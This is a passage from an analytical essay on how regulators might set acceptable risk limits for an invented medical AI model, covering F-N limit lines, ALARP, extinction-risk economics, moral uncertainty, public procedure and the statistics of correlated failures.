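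Regulators usually draw the risk limit on an F-N diagram. The horizontal axis shows a number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis shows F, the yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least N people. Both axes are logarithmic. An analyst lists the accidents a plant could have, estimates the frequency and death toll of each, and adds up the frequencies starting from the deadliest. This gives a curve that falls from left to right. The regulator's limit line also falls, and the plant passes if its curve stays entirely below that line.

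The slope of the line expresses a value judgement. The Dutch rule for hazardous installations limits the chance of an accident that kills 10 or more people to 1 in 100,000 a year. For accidents *n* times as deadly, it divides this limit by *n*². For an accident that kills 1,000 people, *n* is 100, so the limit is divided by 10,000, which gives 1 in a billion a year. Dividing by *n* instead would give a limit of 1 in 10 million.

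With a divisor of *n*, the permitted frequency multiplied by the number of deaths is one expected death every 10,000 years, whether accidents kill 10 people or 1,000. With *n*², it is 100 times lower for accidents that kill 1,000 than for those that kill 10, so the Dutch rule in effect treats a death among 1,000 as 100 times as bad as a death among 10. Its defenders can say that a great disaster overwhelms hospitals, destroys whole communities and damages public trust in ways that scattered deaths do not. Critics can reply that each victim loses just as much either way, and that money spent on preventing one enormous accident might have saved more people if spent on preventing small ones.

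Limit lines can also rank plants oddly. Plant X can have only one kind of accident, which kills 1,000 people and has a yearly chance of 2 in a billion. Plant Y can have accidents that kill 10, 100 or 1,000 people, and its curve touches the Dutch line at all three points. X fails because it is above the line at 1,000 deaths. Y passes, although its expected deaths per year are about 55 times as high. Y is worse even if each accident is weighted by the square of its deaths. Andrew Evans and Neville Verlander criticised limit lines in 1997 for producing inconsistent decisions. For AI, where an attack might kill five people or 5 million, it seems wise to treat such a line as a warning and also look at total expected deaths.

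### Weighing the cost of safety

Cost-benefit analysis, unlike the methods so far, takes into account what a safer product would cost and what people would lose without the product. The regulator lists the good and bad effects of an activity, expresses them in a common unit (usually money) and allows the activity if the benefits are larger. Koessler and colleagues found few regulators that had set limits this way. The main exception is the maritime industry. Its regulators used company revenue as the measure of benefit and calculated the benefit per death in aviation, which has good statistics and an excellent safety record. They then applied the ratio to ships. If airlines earned $1 billion for every death, a shipping business with revenue of $500 million a year would be allowed one death every two years.

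Revenue is a poor measure of what AI is worth. A model that helps a chemist discover an antibiotic may earn its developer $20 that month. Revenue also includes money from products that customers would be better off without.

British regulators instead usually combine two risk limits with the principle of "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which goes back to the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974. Risk above the upper limit is unacceptable whatever it would cost to reduce, and risk below the lower limit is broadly acceptable. Between the two, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the next improvement would cost grossly more than it is worth.

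Suppose a regulator applies the UK nuclear limits of 1 in 10,000 and one in a million to serious injuries from the invented model. The 90 million users whose languages it handles well have a risk of 0.5 in a million a year, which is below the lower limit. The 10 million users whose languages it handles badly have a risk of 5.5 in a million, so they fall in the middle band and the developer has to look for improvements. An extra check on answers in these languages would prevent 50 injuries a year and cost $100 million. If preventing an injury is worth $1 million, the benefit is $50 million and an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject the check. Under ALARP the developer has to install it, provided that "grossly more" means, say, more than three times the benefit. She could still refuse a check that cost $1 billion. (All these figures are illustrative.)

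The figure of three is invented, and the phrase "grossly disproportionate" does not specify a number. Critics quoted by Koessler and colleagues call ALARP vague and blame it for excessive caution and for stifling innovation. Behrens and Özcan describe how Britain's nuclear regulator handles the vagueness case by case. Each operator submits a document that sets out the hazards and argues that reducing them further would cost too much, and the regulator judges it. An AI regulator could do the same, but it would depend heavily on the developer for the figures. Only the developer knows how much a safeguard slows answers, how many customers it drives away and how many months of delay it causes, and the developer has a strong incentive to overstate these figures.

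ALARP is still the most useful of these methods for Harm A. Its upper limit protects each user regardless of the total benefits, and below that limit it requires improvements as long as their cost is reasonable. Decisions about Harm B depend mostly on the two limits, because neither side can say with much confidence how far a given safeguard lowers the chance of an attack.

### Growth against extinction

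All these methods work least well when the possible harm is human extinction. A one-in-a-million yearly chance of extinction just meets the usual individual limit. With 8 billion people alive, it also amounts to 8,000 expected deaths a year, the same as the eight attacks described earlier. The individual limit was not designed for risks to everyone at once. Around a power station with 10,000 neighbours, it allows one expected death per century. Extinction would also prevent all future people from existing, unlike the eight attacks.

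Extending the Dutch line to 8 billion deaths gives a limit of about 1 in 64 sextillion (64 followed by 21 zeros) a year. No test or argument could show that an AI system meets that limit. A regulator who applied it literally would have to ban anything that could imaginably lead to extinction, including many things other than AI.

Economists have tried cost-benefit analysis instead. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024), Jones asks how large a risk of extinction faster growth could justify. In his first model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year and has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. He says he made up the 1%. From American data, he estimates that a year of life is worth about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. Running the AI for another year therefore costs 1% × 6, or 6% of a year's consumption,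 and brings a gain of 10%, so society should go ahead. If the yearly risk is 2%, the cost is 12% and society should stop at once.

Life becomes more valuable as people get richer, so even at a 1% annual risk of extinction, society should stop once a year of life is worth ten years' consumption. How long this takes depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption declines, which economists measure with a coefficient of risk aversion, γ. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing. Consumption then has to rise 55-fold before society stops, which takes 40 years, and the chance of extinction over that period is 1 − e^(−0.01 × 40), or about one in three. If γ is 2, wellbeing approaches a ceiling as consumption grows. Society should then stop after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57% and a total extinction risk of about 4%.

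In his second model, the extinction risk occurs once, when society adopts the AI. These are the largest risks that Jones finds worth taking:

| γ | Growth rises from 2% to 10% a year | Consumption becomes infinite at once | Growth rises to 10% and the death rate halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

If wellbeing has an upper limit, even infinite wealth justifies little extra risk. Longer lives justify far more, because they add years of life, which is also what extinction takes away. In the last column, people live to 200 on average instead of 100.

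The acceptable risk also depends on how much weight future people get. Without medical gains, it falls towards zero as the discount on the future disappears, since the whole future is at stake. With medical gains, it can rise above 90%, because later generations would enjoy longer lives too. In a simpler example from the same paper, the same number of people are born each year and the future is not discounted. Doubling everyone's lifespan then doubles total wellbeing, so a gamble on it breaks even at a 50% chance of extinction. Many readers will take this as a reason to doubt the way the model adds up wellbeing, and Jones notes that the model treats the certain death of 10% of people as no better than a 10% chance that everyone dies.

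Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a more cautious conclusion. They consider AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people and takes over the main decisions in the economy. If its goals match human interests, economic growth could approach 20–30% a year, the historical growth rate of computing hardware. With a realistic degree of risk aversion, a planner acting for humanity would still pay a great deal to lower the risk of extinction, and might prefer not to build the AI unless that risk could be eliminated. Without the model's ceiling on wellbeing, the planner would build the AI despite the risk, but would still pay heavily for safety. Their calculation leaves out accidents and malicious use, so the risk of an attack like Harm B would be additional.

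Better forecasts could narrow some of this range. If researchers could show that AI would not halve the death rate, the 29% in the table would fall towards 4.9%. But forecasts cannot determine how much a person born in 2200 should count. Choosing γ also partly means choosing whose attitude to risk should prevail. Jones told SIEPR, the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, that the entrepreneurs who design AI may be more tolerant of risk than the average person. His model also implies that people on low incomes have more to gain from the gamble than people on high ones, so a single limit would suit some people much better than others.

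### What a delay costs

In Jones's model, society either takes the risk or gives up the technology. In practice, a government or company can also wait until the AI is safer. Beth Barnes, who runs METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, thinks the case for waiting is strong even for someone who cares only about people alive today. She told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in 2025 that she would expect the world to agree that it is "not worth imposing a whole-number percent risk" of destroying civilisation to get AI's benefits sooner. The Irish Times' *‘You should freak out’* reports that she has also said an AI catastrophe might be a young and healthy person's greatest risk of death over the next few years.

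The opposing argument is that delaying AI also leads to deaths. About 60 million people die every year. If AI would halve that number as soon as it arrived, each year of delay would mean 30 million more deaths. A 1% risk of extinction amounts to 80 million expected deaths among people now alive, so by this count, accepting that risk would be worthwhile to avoid a three-year delay but not a two-year one.

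The same arithmetic applies to the Australian survey. On this very hopeful view of AI medicine, a ten-year delay would mean 300 million more deaths. Cutting the risk from 5% to 0.5% would save 360 million lives, if the catastrophe is extinction. The delay, which 80% of respondents favoured, would therefore save slightly more lives than it lost, even on assumptions chosen to favour speed. If AI would prevent only a tenth of deaths, the delay would lose 60 million lives, far fewer than it would save. Counting people not yet born would usually strengthen the case for waiting, although Jones's results show that it need not if later generations also live longer.

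Both sides of this calculation assume that the delay lowers the risk as described in the survey question. If the risk is still 5% after ten years, people will have died without making AI any safer. Barnes's argument is therefore strongest when someone can name the work that would make AI safer and say how long it would take. *‘The AI Dilemma’: An Extension for EAs*, an online post for effective altruists, extends Jones's model to decisions about pausing. In August 2025 its author reported an error in the code that had produced the optimal pauses, which is a reason not to trust any one result. The corrected version finds that some pause is best in certain cases.

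### A limit for Harm B

For illustration, the worked example sets the limit for Harm B at 1 in 10,000 a year. The limit covers attacks anywhere in the world, measured against a pre-AI baseline. If such an attack killed exactly 1,000 people, the limit would allow an average of one death every ten years.

A limit of 1 in 10,000 per year is lenient by some standards. British regulators consider that level of risk unacceptable for an accident with 1,000 deaths in the transport of dangerous substances, and it is 100,000 times what the Dutch rule would allow for a single installation. If ten developers each used their full allowance, the yearly chance of an attack would be close to 1 in 1,000. A stricter limit would be easy to defend morally but harder to check, though that difficulty is a bad reason to settle for a lenient one. A developer who picked 1 in 10,000 because she expected her model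 to pass would be letting her wish to proceed determine the limit.

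## Deciding when the standard itself is disputed

One official may accept every estimate behind a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year for Harm B, the attack that kills at least 1,000 people, and still find the limit ten times too lenient because she gives great weight to people not yet born. Her colleague may find it too strict because it could keep a useful medical assistant off the market. They cannot avoid deciding how strict the limit should be by leaving the question open because, as Koessler and colleagues observe, companies already answer it implicitly whenever they decide to develop or release a model.

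### What people dispute about a limit

Some of the disputes are about quantities. Koessler and colleagues mention the value of a human life, how much weight to give future generations and the environment, and how cautious to be when estimates are very uncertain. If a safeguard costs $50 million and would save ten lives on average, an official who values a life at $10 million would install it, but one who values a life at $2 million would not. People can also disagree about how much extra weight, if any, to give to many deaths in a single event. The Dutch limit line gives them a very large extra weight.

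Officials also have to decide whose attitude to risk to adopt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes a government that can either reduce air pollution, which would add six months to the average life, spread fairly evenly across the population, or prevent fatal road accidents, which would add three months on average by sparing a few people an early death. Someone neutral about risk would prefer cleaner air, while someone who dreads rare disasters might prefer safer roads. The philosopher Lara Buchak argues that a decision-maker should judge the effects on each person by that person's own attitude to risk. Luc Bovens thinks that someone who decides for other people may reasonably be more cautious than those people are.

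Consent is harder to express as a quantity. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Acceptance criteria in Denmark and the EU* includes the principle that other people's activities should not significantly add to the risks of someone's daily life without her consent. A stricter rule that required consent to every risk would forbid driving, since no pedestrian has agreed to each passing car. Sven Ove Hansson proposed instead that a person's exposure to a risk is acceptable if and only if it belongs to an equitable system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. A pedestrian benefits from ambulances and delivery vans. But a villager without internet access may gain little from the invented model, even though a Harm B attack could kill her.

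People who accepted a risk may still object to the result. Contractualists, who hold that moral rules are those nobody could reasonably reject, disagree about when to apply that test. Before release, each of the invented model's 100 million users might accept a one-in-a-million yearly chance of Harm A, serious injury from wrong medical advice, in return for quick answers. A year later, about 100 have been seriously injured, and most of the others have gained a little convenience. "Ex ante" contractualists, who judge the rule by everyone's prospects beforehand, can easily defend the risk, but "ex post" contractualists, who judge it by how each person fares, would struggle to justify it to the 100.

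Someone who believes in rights might instead set a maximum probability of killing an innocent person, say 1 in 1,000 for each release. If two models each carry a chance of 0.8 in 1,000, she may release either one, but releasing both carries a chance of almost 1.6 in 1,000, which exceeds the maximum. Frank Jackson and Michael Smith raised this kind of objection in 2006. Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch replied that the maximum should apply to each potential victim separately. Michael Huemer pointed out that this would allow a developer to expose millions of people to a risk just below the maximum, even though some of them would almost certainly be harmed, but forbid exposing a single person to a risk just above it.

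People also disagree about who should bear the burden of proof. When evidence is lacking, a model stays off the market if the developer has to show that it meets the limit, but is allowed on if the regulator has to show that it doesn't. Supporters of the precautionary principle, which calls for protection before the science is settled, usually place the burden on the developer. But the principle is of limited help when values are disputed. Andreoletti and colleagues note that its formulations address scientific uncertainty, and that science cannot always answer the questions at stake.

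### One regulator in doubt

Suppose a single regulator has the authority to decide but does not know which moral view is right. She can allow the invented model to be released immediately, delay its release until the developer has added safeguards, or refuse it altogether. She takes three views seriously. On a cost-benefit view, she should choose the option with the largest total benefit. On a rights-based view, she must not allow serious risks to people who neither agreed to them nor gain from them. On a precautionary view, she should avoid any real possibility of catastrophe.

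The table shows her credence in each view and a score for how strongly that view favours or opposes each option, with no release set at zero. Like all figures for this model, these numbers are illustrative.

| | Cost-benefit (credence 0.5) | Rights-based (credence 0.3) | Precautionary (credence 0.2) | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate release | 10 | −20 | −50 | −11 |
| Delayed release with safeguards | 6 | 5 | −5 | 3.5 |
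| No release | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The simplest method is to act on the view she finds most credible, which philosophers call My Favourite Theory. She would then allow immediate release, ignoring half of her credence, including the view on which immediate release is a disaster. The method also depends on how she counts views. Suppose she realises that her cost-benefit view is two views, one that discounts future harm and one that does not, and gives each a credence of 0.25. She has not changed her mind about anything, but the rights-based view is now her favourite, at 0.3, so she delays the release.

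Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defended My Favourite Theory in 2014. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gustafsson abandoned it in 2022 because someone who follows it can make a series of choices that is worse in expectation, on every view she takes seriously, than another series she could have chosen. Choosing the option most likely to be right does not help here, because immediate release has a 0.5 chance of being best and the regulator would again ignore how bad release would be if it were the wrong choice.

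Choiceworthiness is the strength of the moral reasons for an option. A regulator who maximises expected choiceworthiness multiplies each view's score for an option by her credence in that view and adds the results, just as she would weigh a drug's possible effects by their probabilities. Delay gets 0.5 × 6 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.2 × (−5) = 3.5, immediate release gets 5 − 6 − 10 = −11, and no release gets 0. So she chooses delay, although only the rights-based view ranks it first.

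### Comparing scales between theories

The weighted sum makes sense only if a point means the same on every view. Suppose the regulator multiplies all the precautionary scores by five, so that immediate release gets −250 and delay gets −25. The precautionary view still ranks the options in the same order, and her credences are unchanged. But the sum for delay is now 3 + 1.5 − 5 = −0.5, so the best option is no release, which scores 0. If she keeps the original precautionary scores and multiplies the cost-benefit scores by ten, immediate release wins with 34 points against 30.5 for delay. She can therefore reach any of the three decisions by changing the scale of a single view.

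The central difficulty with weighing moral views is comparing their scales, and some philosophers, including Brian Hedden, think it has no solution. Nothing in the cost-benefit view determines how many of its points equal one point on the rights-based view. Theories that overlap are easier to compare: if two cost-benefit views differ only about people not yet born, the death of someone alive today can serve as a common unit. A utilitarian and a follower of Kant share no such unit. Some philosophers suggest that all moral theories place actions on a single universal scale, but it is unclear what evidence could favour one of two theories that rank every action identically and differ only in the numbers they assign.

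Ted Lockhart proposed in 2000 that each theory's scores should span the same range from the worst available option to the best. The regulator would divide the cost-benefit scores by 10, the rights-based scores by 25 and the precautionary scores by 50. The weighted sums become 0.06 for immediate release, 0.34 for delay and 0 for no release, and multiplying one theory's original scores by five no longer changes these sums.

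The result now depends on which other options are on the list. Suppose someone adds a fourth option, publishing the model for anyone to download with no safeguards, which scores 0, −200 and −500 on the three views. Nobody would choose it, but it stretches the rights-based range to 205 and the precautionary range to 500, which makes these views' objections to immediate release count for less. Immediate release now gets 0.45 and delay 0.31. A developer who wants immediate release could therefore get it by adding a worse option to the list. In 2020, Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord suggested equalising the variance of each theory's scores across all possible options, so that the result no longer depends on the current list. Someone then has to decide how much each possible option counts towards the variance, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is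 no obvious principle for doing so.

Some theories provide no scores. Kantian ethics, for example, has no scale on which murder is ten times as wrong as lying. The regulator could include such theories by using a voting method, which requires only rankings. If each view's vote, weighted by credence, goes to its top-ranked option, immediate release wins with 0.5. If it goes to every option the view ranks above no release, delay wins with 0.8.

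### How one extreme view can take over

A view with large enough scores can determine the weighted sum even when the regulator gives that view very little credence. Suppose the regulator now gives the precautionary view a credence of only 0.01, with 0.6 for cost-benefit and 0.39 for rights. On the original scores, delay wins easily with a weighted sum of 5.5. But if the precautionary scores were 112 times larger, perhaps because the view counts every future person whom a catastrophe would prevent from existing, the no-release option would win again. Philosophers call this problem fanaticism. It can also favour speed, since a view that assigns astronomical value to reaching an AI-powered future early could outweigh everything else.

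She could ignore views below some minimum credence, but any minimum is arbitrary, and if she ignores one small chance of disaster after another, she may end up accepting a large one. She could also cap the scores. But if she caps the value of saving lives, saving one more person counts for less because she has already saved others, which is hard to defend to that person. If neither remedy satisfies her, she can still recalculate the sum with each view's scores multiplied by two, five and ten. In the original example, delay remains the best option when any view's scores are doubled. She should be more hesitant about a decision that changes under the same test.

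### Bargaining between moral views

Nick Bostrom and others have suggested treating moral theories as delegates to a parliament. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, developed a related idea using the Nash bargaining solution, a standard result in economics. Each theory starts from a disagreement point, which is the score it would get if the negotiations failed. The theories then settle on the option, or lottery between options, that maximises

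(u₁ − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^p₂ × (u₃ − d₃)^p₃

where u is a theory's score for the option, d is its disagreement point and p is the regulator's credence in it.

Suppose that failure to agree leaves each view with its worst score: 0 for cost-benefit, −20 for rights and −50 for precaution. Delay improves on these scores by 6, 25 and 45 points, so the weighted product of the improvements is 6^0.5 × 25^0.3 × 45^0.2, or about 13.8. Immediate release gives the rights-based and precautionary views no improvement, and not releasing gives the cost-benefit view no improvement, so both products are zero. No lottery over these options does better than delay. Multiplying the precautionary scores by five multiplies every product by the same factor and leaves the outcome unchanged, so the regulator does not need a common unit.

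She does need a disagreement point, the outcome if bargaining fails, but no real negotiation takes place, so there is no fact about what that outcome would be. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider several candidates, which give different answers here. If failure means no release, every other option is worse than failure on the precautionary view, so that view blocks them all, and could do so even with a credence of only 0.01. If failure means following one view picked at random, with probability equal to its credence, the solution is itself a lottery with about a 35% chance of immediate release and a 65% chance of delay, which most regulators would not want to explain to the public.

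In the abstract of their 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt say that bargaining seems somewhat less prone to fanaticism than maximising expected choiceworthiness, but they tentatively conclude that it is the worse method overall. In the version published in 2024, they call it an open question whether bargaining is better or worse than one version of the weighted sum.

*Wheeling and dealing* (Plant, 2022) explores a form of bargaining in which a person divides her resources among theories in proportion to her credence in each. With a safety budget of $10 million, the regulator would spend $2 million according to the precautionary view, perhaps on preventing biological attacks. This method suits a budget better than a release decision, which is hard to divide.

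### Options that no view finds terrible

A regulator who distrusts this arithmetic can look for an option that is not terrible on any view. In the example, immediate release is terrible on both the rights-based and the precautionary view. Delay is bad on the precautionary view, but not terrible on any of them. She doesn't need a common unit, because each view has its own standard for "terrible". But the method fails if every option is terrible on at least one view. A doctor might think it terrible to withhold a model that prevents injuries, while an expert on biological weapons thinks it terrible to release it.

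A stricter rule is to choose the option whose worst score is highest. Under this rule the choice is no release, whose worst score is 0, compared with −5 for delay. This rule also compares points across views, and it favours no release because the table sets that option at zero.

Andreoletti and colleagues describe Hansson's method of hypothetical retrospection, which uses imagined futures instead of scores. The regulator imagines each way things might turn out and looks back on her decision from there, judging it by the values and information she had when she made it. She then chooses an option she would find morally acceptable from all of these viewpoints, though there may not be one. For example, she asks whether she could defend having released the model without safeguards after a Harm B attack, and whether she could defend a year's delay to a man who followed a website's bad advice because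 the model was not available. Asking these questions makes her think about particular people, who can be overlooked in a weighted sum.

Brian Weatherson and Elizabeth Harman object to weighing moral views at all. They argue that what a person ought to do depends on which moral principles are true, not on how confident she is in them. Harman adds that if it did depend on her confidence, ignorance of basic morality would excuse wrongdoing. A regulator can reply that she has to decide anyway, and that she has no access to the true principles except through her own uncertain beliefs.

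People can also be uncertain about which method to use, and Sepielli, in *Decision-Making under Moral Uncertainty*, counts this among the most serious problems. If the regulator is unsure whether to add scores or bargain, she seems to need another method for choosing between them, and so on without end. Sepielli has argued elsewhere that taking some of one's doubts into account may still be better than taking none. Here the regulator can also check whether the methods agree. Several of them lead to delay, which is a reason to prefer it, but they do so largely because delay happens to be a good compromise. If she had to choose between immediate release and a permanent ban, no such compromise would be available.

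### When people disagree

The same numbers could describe a society in which 50% of people are convinced of the cost-benefit view, 30% of the rights-based view and 20% of the precautionary view. A government could calculate the weighted sum, but it would have to ask people for their scores. The people who hold the precautionary view could then change the decision from delaying release to preventing it by claiming to care five times as much. A person weighing her own doubts has no reason to exaggerate, and she has a reason to give every view some weight because she thinks each might be true. Someone certain of her view doesn't have that reason, though she may accept a decision she thinks is wrong if she considers the procedure fair.

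People can also disagree without realising it, because "safe" has several meanings. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2020) examines a dispute about Rekognition, Amazon's face-recognition service. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used it to compare photographs of members of Congress with arrest photographs. The software wrongly matched 28 members, a disproportionate number of them people of colour, and the ACLU concluded that it was unsafe for uses such as policing. Amazon replied that the ACLU had set the confidence threshold lower than the company recommended for such a task.

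Dobbe and colleagues argue that the two sides meant different things by protection. For Amazon, the system protected people if it worked as agreed with its customers. For the ACLU, it had to protect anyone the police might misidentify, whether or not an officer had chosen the right setting. The two sides could also disagree about whether robustness means engineers adapting the tool to cities or cities reforming their institutions to suit the tool. A system's resiliency depends on what counts as working well, and some critics deny that face recognition has any legitimate way of working.

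A numerical limit does not remove this vagueness, because people can agree on the number and still disagree about which injuries it covers. The invented model's developer and a patients' group might both accept one serious injury per million users a year. If the model tells users to see a doctor and some are injured after ignoring this advice, the developer may blame the users, while the patients' group may blame the product because the misuse was predictable.

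Dobbe and colleagues doubt that a formula can settle such disputes. They draw on the philosopher Ruth Chang, who holds that two options can be "on a par", meaning that neither is better but they are not equal. If immediate release and delay were exactly equal, making delay slightly cheaper would settle the matter, but it may not if they are on a par. Dobbe and colleagues criticise MacAskill's approach to moral uncertainty because it requires each option to be better than, worse than or equal to every other. On Chang's view, people facing options on a par have to commit to what they want to stand for.

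For AI, Dobbe and colleagues want the people affected to take part in that commitment. They propose ways to dissent while developers design, train and deploy a system, including the option of not building it if objections persist at the design stage. After deployment, people need "exit" (the ability to stop using the system) and "voice" (a way to change it). Exit would help a user who worries about Harm A, but the potential victims of Harm B cannot protect themselves by closing an account, so they need a voice even if they have never used the model.

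### Who should set the limit

A company that sets its own limit weighs its own losses, which are usually smaller than society's. Suppose that a Harm B attack would cost society $100 billion, while the developer could lose at most the $10 billion that the company is worth. A safeguard that cuts the yearly chance of an attack from 2 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000 saves society an average of $10 million a year and the company $1 million. If the safeguard costs $4 million a year, society should want it and the company has no financial reason to install it. (These figures are illustrative too.)

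*Why risk acceptance criteria need to be defined by the authorities* (Abrahamsen and Aven, 2012) reached a similar conclusion about oil and gas. Norwegian regulations required petroleum operators to set their own criteria for acceptable risk, on the principle that an operator is fully responsible for identifying and controlling its hazards. Abrahamsen and Aven used expected utility theory to argue that public authorities should set any such criteria, as in the United Kingdom, because criteria set by industry would not generally serve society as a whole. Koessler and colleagues say the same about AI, and add that regulators have more legitimacy than companies to decide which risks the public must bear.

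The Norwegian principle still has some merit, because an AI developer knows far more about her model than any official does. That knowledge helps her estimate and reduce the risk, but it gives her no special authority to decide how many strangers her product may endanger. A regulator can set that limit and let the developer choose the safeguards that meet it.

An authority also needs to find out what the public thinks. It can hold a consultation, publishing a proposed limit and inviting comments. Consultations are cheap but tend to attract people with time and a stake in the outcome. In a deliberative forum, a smaller group hears the evidence, questions experts and debates before giving a view. The Australians who were evenly divided over a 1% risk of catastrophe might still be divided after a week in such a forum, but the authority would learn whether they disagreed about what AI could do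 for them or about whether anyone should be allowed to take such a risk.

Officials may also find a limit that people accept for different reasons, without first settling the philosophical dispute. Someone who favors cost-benefit analysis could support delaying the invented model because the benefits of the safeguards exceed their costs. Someone who believes in rights could support the delay because the safeguards protect people who never agreed to the risk. A supporter of precaution might accept the delay as the best she can get.

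### Objections to settling it by procedure

The most serious objection is that a procedure only moves the dispute to who takes part. If the invented model's users vote on the limit for Harm B, those who gain from the model decide for everyone else. If one country's citizens vote, they decide for foreigners whom an attack might kill. Children and future generations cannot vote. Dobbe and colleagues make a similar point about groups whom developers never thought of as users, but who are harmed when a system ignores their values.

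No procedure is neutral about who counts, but people who disagree about the value of a life may still agree that those exposed to a risk should have a say in it, or that a company should not judge its own product. The regulator can recruit people from the groups with most to lose, such as users whose languages the model handles badly, and appoint someone to argue for those who cannot attend. Both measures are imperfect, and the choice of an advocate for future generations will be controversial. Still, an excluded group can point to its exclusion and demand a place next time, which is harder when a company decides in private.

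A fair procedure can also produce an unfair limit. A majority may vote for a cheap assistant that mainly injures a minority, such as the 10 million users whose languages the model handles badly. One response is to set a maximum risk to any individual that the vote cannot override. This prevents the majority from imposing unlimited risk on a few people, but someone still has to choose the maximum, and people who prioritize rights will disagree about it with those who prioritize total benefit.

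Finally, public authorities make mistakes, depend on companies for information and sometimes come under their influence. This is a reason to make authorities publish their reasoning, but it doesn't justify letting companies set the limits. For the Harm B limit of 1 in 10,000, the regulator could publish who took part in the decision, what value she put on a life, how she counted future people and the dissenters' reasons. A later regulator who gives more weight to future people could then see which assumption behind the limit to change.

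## Estimating harm when outcomes depend on chance

Suppose a regulator limits Harm A, serious injury from wrong medical advice, to one case per 100 million conversations, and knows for certain that the invented model fails at exactly that rate. She still cannot say how many people it will injure next year. (All figures for this model are illustrative.)

If each conversation goes wrong independently of the others, the yearly number of injuries follows a Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare events with many chances to happen. The probability of exactly *k* injuries is e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!, where λ is the expected number. With 10 billion conversations a year, λ is 100. The standard deviation, a measure of spread around the average, is the square root of λ, or 10. The model will injure between 80 and 120 people in about 19 years out of 20.

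Because of this spread, if the rule forbids more than 100 injuries in any year, a developer whose expected number is exactly 100 will break it in 47% of years. To break it in only one or two years out of 100, she would have to cut the expected number to 80. The regulator could allow for bad luck by raising the maximum to 120, but a developer whose expected number is 110, which is 10% too high, would then pass in about 84% of years.

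Chance matters more when the numbers are small. A group of clinics that accounts for 100 million of the conversations should expect one injury a year, but it will have none in 37% of years and at least three in 8%. Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, points out that developers train models to minimise average error, while a deployed model meets a finite number of cases and may do far more harm in them than its true average suggests. He considers this most serious where a model makes only a few predictions and each can change someone's life, as in medical diagnosis.

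### When one flaw injures thousands

Now suppose all the injuries come from a single flaw. In 1% of years, an update makes the model confuse two drugs, and the error injures 10,000 people before engineers notice. The other years have no injuries. The expected number of injuries is still 100 a year.

| Injuries per year | Independent failures | Shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 100 | 100 |
| Standard deviation | 10 | 995 |
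| Chance of a year with none | Practically zero | 99% |
| 99th percentile | 124 | 0 |
| Average of the worst 1% of years | 128 | 10,000 |

Very little dependence between conversations is enough to cause this. If *N* conversations each have a probability *p* of causing an injury, and ρ is the average correlation between any two of them, the variance of the total (the square of its standard deviation) is *Np*(1 − *p*)(1 + (*N* − 1)ρ). Because *N* is 10 billion, a correlation of about one in a million raises the standard deviation from 10 to almost 1,000. A developer could not detect a correlation that small by comparing pairs of conversations.

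Such flaws are plausible because all 100 million users rely on the same model. A pharmacist who confuses two drugs endangers only her own customers, and the pharmacist in the next town probably makes different mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a few models now underpin applications in healthcare, finance and education, so one fault can spread to all of them. Adding more copies as a check may not help, since copies of one model can all fail on the same input (*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, 2025). *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes how someone who approaches several firms may be rejected by all of them if they use the same model. Similarly, a patient who seeks a second opinion from another health app built on the same model may get the same wrong answer.

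The last two rows of the table measure the tail, the rare bad years. The 99th percentile, which banks call value at risk, is the number of injuries that the model exceeds in no more than 1% of years. For the shared flaw it is zero, because the disaster falls within the 1% that this measure excludes. The average of the worst 1% of years, known as expected shortfall, includes the disaster. A regulator could limit this figure as well as the overall average, but she would have to decide how much of the tail to include, because the figure for the shared flaw falls to 1,000 when averaged over the worst 10% of years. She would also have to decide whether 10,000 injuries at once are worse than 100 a year for a century, which is the disagreement behind stricter limits for large accidents.

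*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) leaves safety out of its overall reliability score because an average can hide rare catastrophes. An AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) could behave safely 99% of the time, cause a catastrophe in the remaining 1%, and still score well.

### How far failures vary between runs

Both patterns appear in tests of real models. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models five times on each of 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks. They switched off the deliberate randomness in the models' choice of words where they could. They scored consistency on each task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of successful runs. A model that always succeeds or always fails at a task scores 1, and one that succeeds four times out of five scores 0.36. Consistency was low for every model,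 and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

Other tests gave similar results. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from the company Centific, tested five agents on 108 professional tasks. Depending on the agent, between 18% and 46% of the tasks changed between pass, partial credit and fail over five runs. In *AgentLens* (2026), a mid-range coding model attempted 32 test scenarios five times. It passed 15 every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16. Its overall quality score still varied little between runs, with a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a scale of 100, much as the yearly count of independent injuries stays near 100 although nobody can predict who will be injured.

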